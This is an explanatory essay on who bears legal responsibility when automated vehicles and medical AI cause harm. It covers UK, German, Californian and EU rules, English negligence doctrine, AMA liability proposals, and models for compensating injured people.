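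A driver's immunity ends if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator experiment, some drivers needed more than 20 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. If a car allowed ten seconds, a driver who needed 12 could be answerable for a crash in the last two. The length of the warning therefore affects both who is to blame and how safe the handover is.

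A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during a journey. The Act leaves the details of this oversight to regulations. Under the Act, the responsible companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, and the penalties are heavier when a death or serious injury is involved. This offence is aimed at conduct like Cruise's failure to mention that its taxi had dragged a woman.

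Victims rely on an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The government aims to complete the system in the second half of 2027 and planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under separate permits. The immunity would not cover someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position, because a safety driver in a test car still has to watch the road.

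### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, provided a "technical supervisor" is available for each one. The supervisor is a person, usually in a control room, who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Supervisors do not have to watch the car continuously, but they must respond when it signals a problem and contact the passengers if it stops.

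The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger someone. This check would have helped in Austin only if the Waymo car had detected the danger to the children by itself. The car had contacted the remote worker because it could not reliably determine whether the bus was loading passengers, so it would have had difficulty checking the worker's answer.

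An injured person can claim from the car's keeper, usually the owner or the company running it, without proving that anyone was careless. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, which reduces the supervisor's financial risk, but the supervisor can still be prosecuted for negligently injuring someone. The keeper must also store data when the supervisor intervenes and when the car crashes or nearly crashes, which makes it easier to establish whether the supervisor had a fair chance to prevent the injury.

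German law also settles part of the dispute over crash dilemmas. A self-driving car's software must put human life above property, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them based on personal characteristics such as age or sex.

### California's notices of noncompliance

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so since 1 July 2026 California police officers who see one break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

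The law sets no fixed fine for the violation, but this may matter less than it seems, because a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large robotaxi company and the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The department will be able to see a pattern in the notices only if officers issue them consistently and it compares them with the miles each fleet has driven.

The same law requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line and to let police and firefighters speak to a remote worker through the car. These requirements help when a car is blocking a fire engine and has to be moved, but they do not oblige anyone to notice that a car is about to pass a school bus.

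### Negligence and the standard of care

In medical law, responsibility starts with the doctor. To prove negligence, the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this probably caused the harm. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough, since careful doctors also make mistakes.

The English standard for medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor restrained him. He sued and lost, because responsible doctors disagreed at the time about whether these precautions were necessary. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. American states use a similar test, usually comparing the doctor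 with a competent doctor in the same speciality.

*Bolam* protects a radiologist who works without AI as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same. That protection will weaken if most of her colleagues adopt AI. *Bolitho* could end the protection sooner, because a court might decide that it is illogical to ignore a cheap and much more accurate tool, even if many doctors do. English courts have already criticised doctors for failing to use an available test when there was a small chance of serious harm.

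### Whether a doctor may disagree with a better machine

Some American legal scholars have predicted that malpractice law will require doctors to use a machine once it is demonstrably better than they are. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes how this could make doctors liable both for relying on wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice.

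Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English doctors have no general duty to follow AI, even if it is more accurate on average. The legal test for negligence is whether a doctor acted reasonably with a particular patient, and the AI's average accuracy may be of little help in judging that.

Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of a harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose software flags a scan that a doctor thinks is normal. A follow-up test costs £300, and a missed cancer does harm worth £100,000. If the software is right in one of 50 such disagreements, skipping the test saves £300 but causes £2,000 of harm on average. If it is right in one of 1,000, the average harm is £100, and skipping the test may be reasonable. English courts consider these factors without applying a formula. The doctor needs to know how often the software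 is right when it disagrees with her, which she cannot work out from its overall accuracy.

Berz also objects that software may be better than the average doctor without being better than a particular doctor. If software misses 8 cancers in 100 and the average radiologist misses 12, a specialist who misses 6 has good reason to trust her own reading. A radiologist who misses 20 has more reason to defer to the software than the average radiologist does. English law holds both radiologists to the same standard, so the specialist would need evidence of her results. Many doctors who think they are better than the software will be wrong.

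In Berz's view, a duty to use or follow AI can arise only if the software has regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on treatments and technology. The doctor must also know how the software was tested and be able to understand, in medical terms, why it gave a particular answer.

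If these conditions hold, a doctor who doesn't use the software has to explain why. The software might have been unavailable, the patient might have refused it, or the patient's case might have differed from those it was designed for. General unease about AI is not enough. A doctor who uses the software but rejects its advice also needs a reason based on the patient or on the software's known limits.

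The endorsement condition is sensible because an ordinary doctor cannot evaluate training data and test results without help. The demand for an explanation is harder to defend. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who were shown which parts of an X-ray a biased model relied on did no better than those who weren't. An explanation may still help a court reconstruct a doctor's decision, even if it doesn't improve that decision.

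Doctors also prescribe drugs without fully knowing how they work. Berz answers that drug approval assures them of safety and effectiveness in a way that current AI approval does not. This is a good reply for poorly tested software, but it becomes weaker as evidence improves. If a large randomised trial showed that an unexplainable program missed 2 cancers in 100 while doctors missed 12, it would be difficult to tell a patient that her doctor could ignore the program because its results could not be explained.

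A duty to defer to the software could also harm patients for whom it works badly. Under English law, a doctor must tell a patient about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz thinks this may include a known higher error rate in the patient's group, but probably not a lack of testing in that group. If a developer never tested its software on a minority, doctors might therefore have no duty to warn patients in that group. But Berz also suggests that relying on software untested in a patient's group could be negligent, which would reduce this problem.

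### Following wrong advice and losing the records

Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because software has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the software and the case fell within its intended use, the doctor would probably have acted reasonably. That would change if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour or the instructions warned against using the software in such cases. Berz suggests that when an illness is grave, a doctor may have a duty to investigate further if the software gives no discernible reason for its answer.

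Berz proposes that hospitals agree in advance on a procedure for disagreements between doctor and software, such as asking a second doctor in serious cases. Patients could also hear both recommendations, although many would struggle to choose between them. Asking a second doctor takes time, so a hospital might do it only when the disagreement could change the treatment.

The patient may also be unable to find out what happened. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital similarly if it fails to save what its software reported and how the doctor responded.

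This gives hospitals a reason to keep records, but only for as long as they have a duty to keep them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations using high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. In the invented mammogram case, the woman found her lump after 14 months. The hospital could have deleted the log eight months earlier without breaking that rule, though other laws on medical records might have required it to keep the log longer.

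### What American doctors are asking for

American guidance has tended to put responsibility on doctors. Law360 reported that Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, was surprised by how much guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards focused on doctors. Cohen thought some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and on developers. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) warns that AI is spreading through healthcare faster than the law can adapt, creating liability problems for doctors, health systems and manufacturers.

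The American Medical Association divided responsibility differently in a framework it set out on 29 October 2026. The framework gives separate duties to doctors, developers and health systems, and builds on earlier guidance about how organisations should govern clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association does not think doctors should have to protect patients from harm caused by AI when they don't control much of its development and use.

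*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. These clauses require one party to a contract to cover the other's losses. A small clinic that signs one may have to pay the developer's legal costs after an error the clinic could not have detected.

In November the association went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' performance and limitations. It wants any hospital, insurer or technology company that requires doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors.

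The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when they have no choice about the software and cannot check it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank emergency patients, and it puts a man with a heart attack near the bottom of the queue. The doctor who sees him three hours later never saw the ranking, so she could not have corrected it. Suing her would also do little to make the hospital choose better software.

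The phrase "as intended" could cause trouble, though, because a developer could write instructions telling doctors to verify every result independently. A doctor who then accepted a wrong result would not have used the product as intended and would lose the shield. Developers already benefit from similar wording. In an Alabama wrongful-death case that Bettelheim describes, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. To make the shield work, a legislature would have to say how much checking a doctor can realistically do.

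The association also wants doctors to keep control of AI. A policy it adopted in June would have AI tools work at the direction of the treating doctor, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. In November, AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguished AI, as a tool, from the practice of medicine. Doctors could have this control and still be shielded from liability for hidden errors, since authority over a tool doesn't help them find such errors. Their control is harder to reconcile with a shield for obvious errors, because a doctor who has the power to reject a plainly dangerous recommendation but approves it without reading it should answer for that.

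Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance, since outsiders struggle to find flaws in software they cannot inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and opposes monitoring duties after sale that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each side has a point. Only the hospital sees what later happens to its patients, and only the developer can compare results across many hospitals, so a rule that made just one of them responsible for monitoring would miss some failures.

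Even if liability is divided fairly between these organisations, patients may still struggle to get compensation. It can be difficult to prove who was at fault and whether the AI caused the injury, according to a report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* and highlighted by the British charity Patient Safety Learning. The parties may blame one another, or may have moved liability between them in contracts the patient has never seen. Shielding doctors from liability would remove the defendant patients can most easily identify, leaving some patients worse off unless the law also made it easier to claim from the developer or hospital.

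### Responsibility in proportion to control

*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* sorts medical AI into four types and proposes linking a doctor's liability to how much control the doctor keeps. When software only presents facts more clearly, for example by sharpening an image, the doctor remains fully responsible for what the patient hears and need not explain the AI's part in it. The doctor's share of responsibility falls as software takes over more of the decision and its reasoning becomes harder to inspect.

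This matches the moral argument that people deserve less blame for what they could not control. But reducing the doctor's share of responsibility helps the patient only if someone else takes on the rest. That should be whoever chose the software, because hospitals should not be able to reduce their staff's responsibility simply by buying more opaque software.

Utah's waiver also works in stages, but it leaves a doctor's name on prescriptions the doctor may never see. When a staged system changes who makes a decision, it should change who is responsible for it at the same time.

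### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has made it easier to claim compensation from developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It imposes strict liability, so the manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

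The directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability because a defect appeared after sale if the defect came from an update it controlled or from its failure to provide a necessary one. It also cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may try to prove otherwise.

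These rules would help the man in the invented driving case if the car's software mistook him for a road sign. They may help the woman with the missed tumour less, because one missed cancer does not make the software defective if regulators approved it knowing that it misses some. She would have a better claim if any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, or if the new X-ray machine had made the software's results much worse than the developer promised.

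The directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, such as importers. It does not make a hospital liable just for using a defective product, and it does not require anyone to supervise the product. National law still governs claims that a hospital was careless.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Its withdrawal matters most when software acts without a doctor. As Berz notes, the proposal treated cases where a doctor acts on AI advice like ordinary negligence, which overlooks how hard that advice can be to question.

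### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, whether or not anyone is hurt. It classes medical software as high-risk if an outside body must approve it as a medical device, which covers most diagnostic AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

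Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a doctor to review every case. Software that clears normal mammograms might therefore comply if trained staff watched its results and could return the clinic to human reading. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so a hospital could train its staff about automation bias and give them a stop button without ever testing whether they notice mistakes. The experiments on supervisors suggest that such a test would be worth adding.

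These requirements do not yet bind the makers of medical AI. Much of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the original timetable gave makers of AI in medical devices until August 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone that deadline to 2 August 2028. Cars fall largely outside these provisions because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle approval rules. Lawmakers are meant to take the Act's oversight requirements into account when they update those rules.

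### Four ways to pay for one injury

Suppose the man whose leg the driverless car broke has lost £60,000 in earnings and treatment costs. His chances of recovering that money depend on how the law handles compensation.

| Scheme | Is he paid? | Does the company have reason to prevent the next injury? | Must anyone explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Only if he proves carelessness | Yes, if victims can usually prove it | Often in a trial, seldom in a settlement |
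| Strict liability | Yes, if he proves a defect, or under some laws just that the car hurt him | Yes, even if it was careful | Only as far as the claim requires |
| Compulsory insurance that pays first | Yes, usually quickly | If premiums follow its record or the insurer recovers the money | Mainly to the insurer |
| No-fault fund | Yes, if the injury qualifies | If its contributions follow its record | Only if the fund or another body investigates |

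Suppose a software improvement would cost the company £2 million a year and prevent 50 such injuries, which together cost the victims £3 million. The improvement is worth making, but the company may not make it unless it would otherwise have to pay more than £2 million of the victims' costs.

Under a fault system, if only a third of victims could prove carelessness, the improvement would save the company £1 million in compensation, which is less than the improvement costs. Under strict liability covering all 50 victims, it would save the full £3 million. A no-fault fund to which five companies contributed equally would pay every victim, but the company that made the improvement would save only £600,000, because its competitors would share the rest of the saving. Charging each company for the injuries its own cars caused would restore the incentive to make the improvement.

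Insurance has a similar weakness if the insurer charges every robotaxi company the same premium, because a company then pays no less for running a safer fleet. Britain's 2018 law partly avoids this by letting the insurer recover its payment from whoever was responsible. The insurer can also hire engineers and examine the car's data more easily than an injured person can.

A compensation fund is harder to design for missed diagnoses than for car crashes. A car that breaks someone's leg has clearly caused the injury, but a patient whose tumour the software missed already had it when she was scanned. The fund would have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped her, or pay everyone whose cancer the software missed, including people whose treatment would have been the same. It would also have to decide whether to compensate patients whose tumours a radiologist missed. If it excluded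 them, two patients with the same injury would be treated differently, with only the one whose scan was read by software eligible for compensation.

Berz suggests considering no-fault schemes for limited areas where AI is so opaque that establishing responsibility is impracticable. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* takes driverless cars as a model and recommends that insurance or a fund compensate patients while a separate system investigates accidents and shares what it learns. The investigation is essential because patients who are compensated without a lawsuit lose the power to demand evidence in court. Without another duty to keep and disclose records, the woman could receive her money and never learn that a manager had ignored a warning about the software.
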